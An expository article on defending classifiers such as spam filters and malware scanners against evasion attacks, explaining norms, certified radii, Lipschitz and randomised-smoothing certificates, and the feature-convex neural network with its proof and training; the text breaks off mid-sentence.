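# Convex deep networks for recognising evasion attacks, and the robustness guarantees they support

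## Evasion attacks, certificates and three uses of convexity

An evasion attack alters an input so that an already trained classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Spam filters and malware scanners are the usual targets, because people profit when spam or malware gets through. The attacker does not change the classifier; corrupting its training data is a different attack, called poisoning. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers were studying evasion of spam filters by 2004. Convexity, a geometric property of some sets and functions, can make it possible to prove that a classifier resists such attacks on a given input. Some neural networks have convexity built in, while for others it is a tool for analysis or training.

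### Padded spam and padded malware

Spammers evade filters by obscuring words typical of spam or adding words typical of honest mail. Malware authors can do much the same, and in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues measured how much they must add to a PDF file to evade detection. Their scanner classified each file by counting how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only increase the counts. When the scanner was set to allow false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds the results, missed almost every malicious file once the attacker had added five to ten keywords. An attacker who trained a substitute classifier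 on 100 files, labelled by querying the real one, did nearly as well as one who knew every weight.

The threat model is the set of changes an attacker can make. In the PDF test, the attacker could only add keywords, up to a stated number.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would move it into a chosen class, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hardly visible. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely legible, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06 found by search reduced its accuracy to zero. Other networks,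 including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the adversarial examples.

### Why testing against known attacks failed

In the PDF experiment, the neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the linear classifier, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to a flaw in their attack. Their search followed the slope of the classifier's score downhill, and the network's score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the search stopped almost where it began. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked again.

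Researchers kept making this mistake for years, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and showed that attackers could evade all of them. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they hid the slope an attacker would follow without removing the adversarial examples. A later evaluation tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all. In each case the attackers designed their method around the particular defence, which the defenders had not done in their own tests.

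Attackers have a logical advantage, because a single permitted change that works is enough to defeat a defence. Even adversarial training, the most durable of the empirical defences, does not rule out such a change. It searches for damaging changes during training and teaches the network to withstand them, but the search is approximate. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the true worst case. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that early failures have made researchers too distrustful of new defences, and that too few threat models respect real-world constraints. The second complaint seems fair, and proofs do not resolve it, because a proof covers only the changes in its threat model.

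### Classifying correctly and flagging tampering

"Recognising" an evasion attack can mean two things. A scanner may correctly label the padded file as malware, or a separate check may flag that someone has tampered with the input, without determining what the input is. *When Not to Classify* (2017) takes the second approach and treats attacks as anomalies to detect at test time.

A system can classify a tampered input correctly without detecting the tampering, or detect the tampering without classifying the input correctly. For example, a scanner may still label a padded file as malware without flagging the padding, and a flag on a doctored photograph of a road sign does not identify the sign. The guarantee for correct classification is a proof that the label cannot change, whereas a certified detector provably flags every successful attack within a stated size, though it may also raise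 false alarms on untampered inputs.

### How large is a change?

Deciding whether a change is "within a stated size" requires a way to measure its size. For example, the image x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) has three pixels, each a grey level between 0 and 1. If an attacker raises the second pixel by 0.3 and lowers the third by 0.4, the change is δ = (0, 0.3, −0.4).

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single change, 0.4. A norm ball of radius r is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. With three pixels, the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron, the ℓ2 ball is a round ball and the ℓ∞ ball is a cube.

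The appropriate norm depends on the attack. In the PDF test, the ℓ1 norm was the number of added keywords. An ℓ∞ ball describes a small change to every pixel at once. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an ℓ2 radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

Now give the image a score, g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, and let the classifier answer "malicious" whenever the score is positive. The original image scores 0.6. The altered one scores −0.5 and gets through. How small could a successful change have been? The answer depends on how much damage a budget of one unit can do, and the dual norm measures exactly that:

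$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta$$

Here w = (2, −1, 2) is the vector of weights. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker changes the score most by putting the entire change into one pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount, and the absolute weights add up, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Dividing the score by the dual norm of w gives the distance at which the score can first reach zero.

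| Norm | Size of the example change | Dual norm of the weights | Distance at which the score can reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.30 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.20 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 5 | 0.12 |

### Certificates

The last column of the table lists three certified radii. A certificate is a proof that no change within the threat model alters the classifier's answer at a given input. The certified radius is the radius of the norm ball for which the proof holds. For a linear classifier, one division gives the exact distance to the nearest input where the answer changes. For a deep network, this distance is usually too hard to compute, so a certificate gives a safe radius that may be much smaller.

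Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable but not that it is correct. If a scanner labels malware harmless, a certificate for that answer proves only that the scanner will give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. It equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and cannot rise as the radius grows.

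Malware and spam detectors need certificates only for the sensitive class, the class that attackers try to escape. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that a spammer wants spam to pass as honest mail and never the reverse. Certified accuracy on the sensitive class means little without the accuracy on harmless inputs, because a scanner that calls every file malware has an infinite certified radius on malware but is useless.

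### Convex sets, convex functions, subgradients

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. All norm balls are convex; a crescent is not. A function g is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two points on it:

$$g(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)y) \le \lambda g(x) + (1-\lambda) g(y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

It follows that a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. To see why, start at x and go a small fraction t of the way towards y. The chord condition limits the rise over that step to t times the full difference g(y) − g(x). Divide by t and let it shrink to zero, and the left side becomes the slope of g at x in the direction of y. So

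$$g(y) \ge g(x) + s \cdot (y - x) \quad \text{for every } y$$

where s is the gradient at x. Where the function has a kink and no single gradient, some vector s still satisfies the inequality. Any such vector is a subgradient. The function |x| has a kink at 0, and every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient there.

The inequality is valuable because s is measured at one point but the conclusion holds everywhere. For example, g(x) = x² − 1 has value 8 and slope 6 at x = 3. The tangent line there reaches zero at about x = 1.67, so g is positive at every point to the right of that, without checking them individually. This estimate is conservative, since g actually reaches zero at x = 1. The inequality gives a lower bound on the score but no upper bound, which suits a problem where the attacker always wants to push the score down.

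### Three places for convexity

Convexity can enter a neural network's defence in the input, in a bound on the outputs, or in the weights.

A network may be convex as a function of its input. A single gradient then gives an easy lower bound on the score for all altered versions of a file. The feature-convex classifier of Pfrommer and colleagues, which applies a convex network to simple transformed features, takes this approach.

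An ordinary network has no such shape, and the set of outputs it can produce from a norm ball of inputs is in general not convex. That set can still be enclosed in a larger convex one, called a convex relaxation. The larger set is easy to search for its worst point, and if that point is safe, so is every output the network can produce from the ball. Complete verification, which answers the question exactly, is much harder. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

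Finally, the problem of finding the weights may be convex. The best weights are then easy to find, because the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

These are separate properties that are easy to confuse because they share a name. For any v ≥ 0, the small network v·max(0, ux) is convex in its input x. Suppose we train it to output 1 at x = 1. The weights (u, v) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit exactly, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives about 1.56. The error is larger at the midpoint than at either end, so the training problem is not convex in the weights. Conversely, fitting the single weight a in the model a·sin(x) by least squares is a convex problem, though the model is not convex in x. One can also draw a convex enclosure around the outputs of any network, so having such an enclosure does not show that the network itself is convex. In particular, convex training by itself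 gives no certificate.

### Two routes that do not need a convex network

Convex methods have competitors, and two of them serve as yardsticks. One rests on the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a score g is positive at x and cannot fall by more than L per unit, the attacker has to travel at least g(x)/L to bring it to zero. With several classes, the relevant quantity is the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, built a certification and training method on this relation. For the ℓ2 norm the certified radius is

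$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The √2 appears because a single change in the outputs can lower the winning class's score and raise a rival's at the same time. For the linear score above, L is the dual norm of the weights, and the binary formula gives the radii in the table. For a curved function, the Lipschitz bound uses the steepest slope anywhere, whereas the tangent bound for a convex function uses the slope at x.

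It is hard to find a usable L for a deep network. One can multiply the bounds for the individual layers, but the product can be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers of a well-known image network. Their product is roughly 790,000, so a margin of 10 would certify an ℓ2 radius of less than 0.00001. They noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, while a small one would limit them. Later designers therefore constrained every layer so that L is at most 1 for the whole network. Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds of network on one small colour photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network certified a radius of about 0.24 in a single pass.

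Even a guarantee from this kind of theorem depends on the correctness of the program that applies it. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of one published Lipschitz certifier found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a great many of them.

Randomised smoothing takes a different approach and builds a new classifier out of an old one. Make many copies of the input, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classify them all, and return the majority answer. Suppose there are two classes and the winning one has probability p, greater than one half, under this noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority answer cannot change for any alteration of ℓ2 size below

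$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. When p is barely above one half, the radius is close to zero.

The proof uses the worst base classifier that still answers correctly on a fraction p of the noisy copies, which is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change δ. Moving the input by δ reduces that classifier's share of correct answers to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument does not depend on the structure of the base network, so the network can be any size. The same radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input, and dividing Φ⁻¹(p)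 by 1/σ gives σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. More noise allows larger radii but obscures the picture, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% for the classifier tuned for radius 0.5 to 44% for the one tuned for radius 3. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, put the largest radii from smoothing at about 3, against about 0.5 for Lipschitz networks. The sampling is slow, however, and Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph.

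## The feature-convex classifier and the proof of its certified radius

Spam filters and malware scanners usually compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. Pfrommer and colleagues state their certification problem for classifiers of this kind. Class 1 is the sensitive class, such as malware, and class 2 is everything else. For an input x with score g(x), the answer is

$$f_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) + \tau > 0 \\ 2 & \text{if } g(x) + \tau \le 0 \end{cases}$$

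where the operator chooses the number τ. Whenever the answer is 1, the classifier must supply a radius r(x) such that every change smaller than r(x) leaves the answer at 1. When the answer is 2 it supplies nothing, on the assumption that nobody gains by making a harmless file look like malware. The same assumption is natural in fraud detection, hate-speech removal and the screening of insurance claims. It can fail: someone who wants a rival's mail blocked, or who wants to bury analysts in false alarms, attacks in the other direction.

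Earlier defences used the asymmetry, but mostly against attackers who only add material, like the one in the PDF test. A norm ball also includes changes to the file's existing content.

### What the threshold trades

Raising τ moves more inputs into class 1 and enlarges their certified radii, but it lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) on class 2. Pfrommer and colleagues plot certified accuracy as a surface over all radii and thresholds. This surface is a robust version of the receiver operating characteristic, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies.

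Most rival methods are too slow to compute the whole surface, so the researchers compare methods at the single threshold where clean accuracy is the same on both classes. With a convex network, they read this threshold off the ordinary curve. With randomised smoothing, shifting the underlying classifier's threshold affects the majority vote only indirectly, so they run a binary search over the test set until the two accuracies differ by less than 1%.

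Setting the threshold τ so that both classes have equal accuracy is a fair way to compare methods, but few operators would run a malware scanner at that threshold. If it produces more false alarms than they can accept, they have to lower τ, which shrinks every certified radius.

### A network that is convex in its input

The score has to be a convex function of the input, and a deep network normally is not. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, showed how to build one that is. They designed their networks to make predictions by minimisation, not for security. To complete a photograph of a face, for example, the program searched for the missing half that gave the lowest output, and convexity made the search tractable.

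In the form that Pfrommer and colleagues use, a network with L layers computes

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(C_1 x + b_1)$$

$$z_l = \text{ReLU}(A_l z_{l-1} + C_l x + b_l) \quad \text{for } l = 2, \dots, L-1$$

$$g(x) = A_L z_{L-1} + C_L x + b_L$$

where no entry of A₂, …, A_L is negative. The matrices C and the offsets b can have any sign. The last layer has no ReLU, so the score can be negative.

Each step preserves convexity. An affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, is convex whatever the signs of its weights, so the first layer's weights are unrestricted. The ReLU that follows is convex and never decreases, and applying such a function h to a convex function u gives another convex function. At any point between x and y, u is at or below the chord between u(x) and u(y). Since h never decreases, h(u) there is at most h of the chord's value, and since h is convex, that is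 at most the value of the chord between h(u(x)) and h(u(y)).

Both properties of h matter. Squaring is convex but decreases on negative numbers, so squaring the convex function x² − 1 gives a W-shaped curve, which is not convex.

In the next layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's convex outputs. Multiplying the chord condition by a non-negative weight preserves it, and so does adding several such conditions together. A negative weight reverses it. For example, −ReLU(x) is 0 at x = −1 and −1 at x = 1, so the chord is at −0.5 when x = 0, but the function is above it at 0. Adding C_l x + b_l preserves convexity because that term is affine. Another ReLU follows, and the argument repeats for each layer up to the score.

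The matrices C_l carry the input directly to later layers, and Amos and colleagues call these connections passthrough layers. An ordinary network can do without them because its hidden units can copy the input forward, for instance as x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A convex network cannot copy the input this way because the subtraction would need a negative weight on a hidden unit.

Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are linear, so they fit the same scheme if their weights are non-negative. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, also fits because it is convex and non-decreasing. Amos and colleagues point out that well-known image networks become input-convex under these restrictions.

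They also designed a partially convex version, which is convex in some inputs and unrestricted in the others. Pfrommer and colleagues use the fully convex version. The partially convex version could suit a filter with some inputs that the attacker cannot change, since a tangent bound needs convexity only in the inputs that can change.

Despite the restriction, these networks can approximate any convex function as closely as desired, given enough depth and width. *Fast and Reliable $N-k$ Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) applies this result to power grids. The set of safe operating conditions in that problem is convex, so the region where a network's output is at most zero can approximate it well. The network's convexity also makes a reliability condition tractable to check, and the method rescales the weights so that the condition holds. Harmless files, however,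 need not form a convex set, so the classifier needs one more component.

### The feature map

With a convex score, the region that the classifier calls harmless is always convex. Pfrommer and colleagues relax this by computing simple features first and applying the convex network to them:

$$\varphi(x) = (x - \mu,\ |x - \mu|)$$

Here μ is the average pixel value for each colour channel in the data, and the absolute value applies to each pixel separately. An image with d pixel values becomes 2d features. A feature-convex classifier is any function g(φ(x)) where g is convex and φ has a known Lipschitz constant.

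If pixel i changes by δᵢ, the first copy in φ changes by δᵢ and the absolute value changes by at most |δᵢ|. The sum of the absolute changes therefore at most doubles, so the Lipschitz constant of φ is at most 2 for the ℓ1 norm. The sum of the squared changes also at most doubles, so the constant is at most √2 for the ℓ2 norm. The largest absolute change does not grow, so the constant is at most 1 for the ℓ∞ norm.

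The combined score is generally not convex in x. For example, with one pixel and μ = 0, the function g(u, v) = 1 − v is affine in the features and therefore convex, but g(φ(x)) = 1 − |x| has a peak at zero. The sensitive region is the interval between −1 and 1, and the harmless region consists of the two pieces on either side.

*Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) also places a convex network after a feature map. The map is invertible so that the method can trace out inputs that share a prediction. A certificate requires a bound on how much the map stretches a change in the input, but it doesn't require the map to be invertible.

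### The theorem and its proof

Set τ to zero, and suppose that the classifier puts x in class 1, so that g(φ(x)) is positive. Let s be a subgradient of g at φ(x), which is simply the gradient wherever g has no kink. The theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues says that the answer stays at 1 for every change δ smaller than

$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\text{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|s\|_*}$$

The attacker's changes and the Lipschitz constant use the same norm, and the gradient uses its dual. The proof takes three inequalities:

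$$\begin{aligned} g(\varphi(x+\delta)) &\ge g(\varphi(x)) + s \cdot (\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)) \\ &\ge g(\varphi(x)) - \|s\|_*\,\|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\| \\ &\ge g(\varphi(x)) - \|s\|_*\,\text{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\delta\| \end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. The second follows from the definition of the dual norm of the gradient, which is the most the tangent's value can change per unit of movement in the features. The third uses the Lipschitz constant to bound that movement in terms of the size of the attacker's change to the input. If ‖δ‖ is less than r(x), the last line is positive and the classifier still outputs 1.

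The formula is undefined if the subgradient is zero, but this can happen only in the trivial case where the classifier puts every input in class 1. A zero subgradient would make the tangent plane flat at a positive height, so g would be positive everywhere.

In a later article, Pfrommer and colleagues describe the radius as the classifier's confidence divided by its sensitivity. Adding a threshold changes only the numerator, to g(φ(x)) + τ. Computing the radius takes one forward pass for the score and one backward pass for the gradient, and the same two passes are enough for all three norms. The computation involves no sampling, so the certificate has no probability of error, unlike a smoothing certificate.

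The tangent's slope is essential to the argument. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives a counterexample to a published certificate that measured how flat a network's loss was but left out the slope. For an allowed rise in loss of 0.0001, the published formula certified a radius of 0.0299, but a change of size 0.01, within that radius, raised the loss by 0.00232, over twenty times the allowance. The paper also points out that a radius in feature space gives a guarantee about inputs only if there is an independent proof of the feature map's Lipschitz constant. A useful constant is hard to find for features that a deep network has learned, as the previous section described, but finding one for φ takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

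The peak 1 − |x| illustrates the formula on a non-convex score. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the gradient of g in the features is (0, −1), whose dual norm is 1 for all three norms. The certified radii are 0.5 for ℓ1, 0.71 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞. The three norms are equal for a single pixel, and the true distance to the decision boundary is 1, so the Lipschitz constant makes the ℓ1 radius half the true distance.

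The certified radius must use the gradient of g with respect to the features. Software that differentiates 1 − |x| directly, and takes the slope of |x| at zero to be zero, would compute an infinite radius at the peak.

### A worked example

Let φ be the identity, so that the features are just the input, and take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2) - 1$$

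The output adds the two units with weight 1, so g is convex even though the first layer contains a negative weight. At x = (0, 3) both units equal 3 and the score is 5. Both units are active, so the gradient is (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 2). Its dual norm is 2 for ℓ1, √5 for ℓ2 and 3 for ℓ∞, and dividing the score of 5 by each norm gives the certified radii.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Certified radius | True distance to the boundary |
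|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| ℓ2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.36 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 1.67 | 2.33 |

The ℓ1 certificate happens to be exact, because lowering x₂ by 2.5 brings the score to zero while both units stay active. For ℓ2, the tangent plane reaches zero at (−1, 1), a distance of 2.24, but the actual score there is 1. On the way to that point, 2x₁ + x₂ becomes negative and the first unit switches off, so the score then falls more slowly than the tangent plane. The nearest input that evades the classifier is (−1/3, 2/3), at a distance of 2.36. The ℓ∞ certificate is the most conservative of the three and covers about 70% of the true distance.

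At (0, 3), the tangent bound certifies no larger a radius than a Lipschitz bound, because the gradient there is the steepest anywhere. It certifies a larger one at (−3, 0), where only the second unit is active, the score is 2 and the gradient is (−1, 1), with Euclidean length 1.41. The tangent bound gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.41, which is exact. A Lipschitz bound divides the score by the steepest slope anywhere, 2.24, and certifies 0.89.

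### When the exact radius is computable

If φ is the identity, finding the nearest evading input means minimising ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0. This problem is convex because both the objective and the set of inputs classified as harmless are convex. In the example, two tangents are enough to solve it. Any evading input must satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, from the tangent at (0, 3), and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, from the tangent at (−1, 1), where the first tangent reached zero. The closest point to (0, 3) that meets both conditions is (−1/3, 2/3). Its score is exactly zero, so it is the nearest evading input.

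For a larger network, one can adapt a linear program that Amos and colleagues give for minimising the output. The adapted program replaces each equation z = ReLU(…) with the two inequalities z ≥ … and z ≥ 0, and requires the final score to be at most zero. These inequalities allow hidden values that are too large, but the weights on hidden units are non-negative, so inflated values cannot lower the score. If the score is at most zero with inflated values, it is also at most zero with the true ones. The problem is a linear program with an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ objective, while an ℓ2 objective is quadratic.

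This substitution fails in an ordinary ReLU network because increasing a hidden value that has a negative weight lowers the score. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the usual alternative for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, a mixed-integer program whose integer variables in effect record which units are on. Such programs scale poorly, and this formulation is unavailable for networks with smooth activation functions.

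Amos and colleagues did not recommend their linear program in practice because it would have to be solved every time the network makes a prediction. This is slow because the program needs a variable for every hidden unit, and standard solvers must invert large matrices and make little use of the graphics processors that run neural networks quickly. But someone auditing a few hundred files could wait for the solver, particularly with networks as small as those Pfrommer and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, which have 250 hidden units.

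With the feature map, the problem is no longer convex in x. One can still compute the exact distance from φ(x) to the zero-score region in feature space and divide it by Lip(φ). This gives a valid radius at least as large as the one from the tangent, but it may still be too small, because the attacker can reach only feature lists of the form φ(x′), and the nearest point with a zero score may not be one of them.

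Exact certificates also exist for some networks that are not convex. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that any ReLU network can be rewritten as the minimum of several convex functions, each of which is the maximum of several affine functions. An attacker needs to lower only one of these convex functions to lower the overall score, so the method can check each one separately. It finds exact answers efficiently once the network is in this form, though the amount of computation depends on the form's size. Anderson's doctoral thesis, *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (2024), develops this approach and the feature-convex classifier in separate chapters.

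### Why the other class has no certificate

To guarantee a harmless classification, we must show that the score stays at or below zero throughout the ball, which means finding its maximum there. A tangent plane doesn't help, because it bounds a convex function only from below. In the worked example, the score at (0, 0) is −1 and zero is a subgradient, so the tangent plane gives only a lower bound of −1.

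Maximising a convex function over a ball is hard in general, but it is tractable for an ℓ1 ball when φ is the identity. Every point in an ℓ1 ball is a weighted average of its corners, so a convex function takes its largest value at a corner. An ℓ1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners. Around (0, 0) with radius r, the largest corner score is 2r − 1, so the harmless classification holds up to exactly r = 0.5. For a 784-pixel digit, checking every corner takes 1,568 forward passes. The same method is impractical for the ℓ∞ ball, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and doesn't apply to the ℓ2 ball, which has none.

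A global Lipschitz constant would give harmless inputs a certified radius too, though often a small one. Designers who want the tangent certificate must decide before training which class is sensitive, and give that class the positive score.

### More than two classes

Pfrommer and colleagues describe two ways to add classes while keeping one of them sensitive. In one, a feature-convex classifier first separates the sensitive class from everything else, and any other classifier sorts the rest. The guarantee covers only the first decision. They tested a version of this on malware, where the convex network decided between "clean" and "malware" and an ordinary network named the family. A certificate there means that no change within the certified radius will make the file pass as clean, though such a change may still alter the family name.

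The other way uses one network with a separate score for each class. The sensitive class, class 1, has a convex score g₁, and every other class i has a concave score gᵢ, which is a convex function with its sign reversed. The difference g₁ − gᵢ is then convex, so the theorem gives a radius within which g₁ stays above gᵢ. The smallest of these radii is the certified radius. If all the scores were convex, each difference would be one convex function minus another, which need not be convex, and the tangent argument would fail. This is why the two-class version has a single score instead of the usual one per class.

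### Training under the constraint

Training remains a non-convex problem, as Amos and colleagues stress. Pfrommer and colleagues train by ordinary gradient descent and set any forbidden negative weight to zero. They say in one place that they do this after each epoch (a full pass through the data) and in another that they do it after each gradient step. The theorem depends only on the finished network, so either schedule gives valid certificates as long as that network has no forbidden negative weights.

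Other researchers square the weights inside the network, which guarantees that they are nonnegative, or add a penalty that discourages negative weights. A penalty may leave a few small negative weights, in which case the proof no longer applies.

For digits and malware, the network has two hidden layers, of 200 and 50 units, with passthrough connections and no feature map. It has three convolutional layers for clothing and five for colour photographs of cats and dogs. Instead of using passthrough connections, these convolutional networks add each layer's input to its output, which preserves convexity because it amounts to a weight of +1. The first convolution may have negative weights, and a larger filter in that layer generally improved results. On the cats and dogs, the feature map raised clean accuracy but generally reduced the certified radii because of its Lipschitz constant.

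The radius has the gradient's size in its denominator, so the training also penalises steep gradients, a technique called Jacobian regularisation. Multiplying g by any positive constant leaves the radius unchanged, so shrinking the whole score would not help. A larger radius requires a high score on sensitive inputs without a steep slope, so the main training loss encourages a high score while the penalty limits the slope. On the cats and dogs, a stronger penalty gave larger radii but somewhat lower clean accuracy, and increasing it beyond a certain strength brought little more benefit.

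The choice of starting weights is a weaker point. Standard methods draw them at random around zero, which does not work here because the weights cannot be negative. Pfrommer and colleagues instead drew them uniformly between 0 and 0.003, or between 0 and 0.005 for convolutions. They found that this stabilised training, but called for a more principled method.

Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) worked out such a scheme in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*. When every weight is positive, each layer adds up non-negative numbers, so the average unit value increases from layer to layer and the units within a layer become correlated. Hoedt and Klambauer cancel the increase with a negative offset. They draw the weights from a log-normal distribution, which produces only positive numbers, and choose its mean and variance to keep the correlation between units at one half.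 A correlation of zero would require the average weight to be zero, and at a correlation of one all the units would carry the same information. For a layer with 100 inputs, the formulas give weights with mean 0.018 and standard deviation 0.1, and an offset of about −0.74.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fully connected convex networks initialised this way almost matched the accuracy of unrestricted ones. Convex networks with standard starting weights did worse, with or without passthrough connections. On twelve tasks of predicting whether a molecule is toxic, the average area under the receiver operating characteristic rose from 78.3% to 80.6%. These networks did well without passthrough connections, which Amos and colleagues had argued are needed for expressive power.

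Hoedt and Klambauer measured accuracy, not certified radii, so their experiments do not show that better starting weights lead to stronger certificates. They also did not get good results with convolutional convex networks, which Pfrommer and colleagues use to classify images of clothing and of cats and dogs. Hoedt and Klambauer suspect that the correlations between units are more complicated in convolutional layers.

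## Cats against dogs: what a convex network can and cannot separate

An input-convex classifier assigns a picture to class 2, the harmless class, when its score is at most zero. If the score is at most zero for two pictures, convexity means it is also at most zero for every blend of them. Class 2 is therefore always a convex set, and class 1, the sensitive class, is everything outside it. Ordinary networks don't have this restriction. If cats are class 1 and dogs are class 2, the pixel-by-pixel average of any two pictures labelled "dog" is also labelled "dog". If class 2 contains a picture and its photographic negative, it also contains their average, which is uniform grey.

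Pfrommer and colleagues call an ordered pair of sets (X₁, X₂) convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of X₂ and no point of X₁. Every convex set that contains X₂ also contains the convex hull of X₂, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A pair of finite sets is therefore convexly separable exactly when no point of X₁ is such a weighted average of points of X₂.

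### A ring and its centre

Whether a convex network can separate two classes can depend on which one is the sensitive class. Suppose one class forms a cluster around the origin of a plane and the other surrounds it in a ring. If the ring is the sensitive class, a disc over the cluster separates the two. If the cluster is the sensitive class, no convex network can separate them, because the region assigned to the ring must be convex, and any convex set that contains the ring also contains its centre.

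The feature map φ(x) = (x, |x|) repairs this. Let the ring have radius 3 and the cluster radius 1. The sum |x₁| + |x₂| is at least 3 on the ring and at most 1.41 in the cluster, so the score

$$g = 2.5 - |x_1| - |x_2|$$

is positive on the cluster and negative on the ring. It is affine in the features and therefore convex in them, so the usual formula applies. At the origin it certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.25, while the true distance to the boundary is 1.77.

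The repair depends on where the absolute value folds. If we move the common centre of both classes to (10, 10), every coordinate is positive, so |x| equals x and the cluster is again inside the ring's convex hull. For images, Pfrommer and colleagues put the fold at the average pixel value, so the map can help only when the pixel values in the data fall on both sides of that average.

### Every convexly separable data set has a perfect fit

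Without a feature map, convex separability is the only restriction, because every closed convex set is the class 2 region of some convex score. One such score is the distance to the set, which is zero inside and positive outside. To see that this distance is convex, take two points and the nearest point of the set to each. The midpoint of the two nearest points is also in the set, and its distance from the midpoint of the original points is at most the average of the two original distances. The same argument works for any other weighted average of the two points.

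Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex ReLU network can match any input-convex classifier on a bounded region, except on a set of inputs whose volume can be made as small as desired. On a finite training set, the network can match the classifier at every point. Their proof approximates the classifier's score from below, so class 2 points never get a positive score by mistake. Each class 1 point gets a positive score once the approximation is close enough, and because there are finitely many of these points, one approximation works for all of them.

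One can also write a suitable network down directly. For each class 1 point xᵢ, let pᵢ be the nearest point in the hull of class 2, and define

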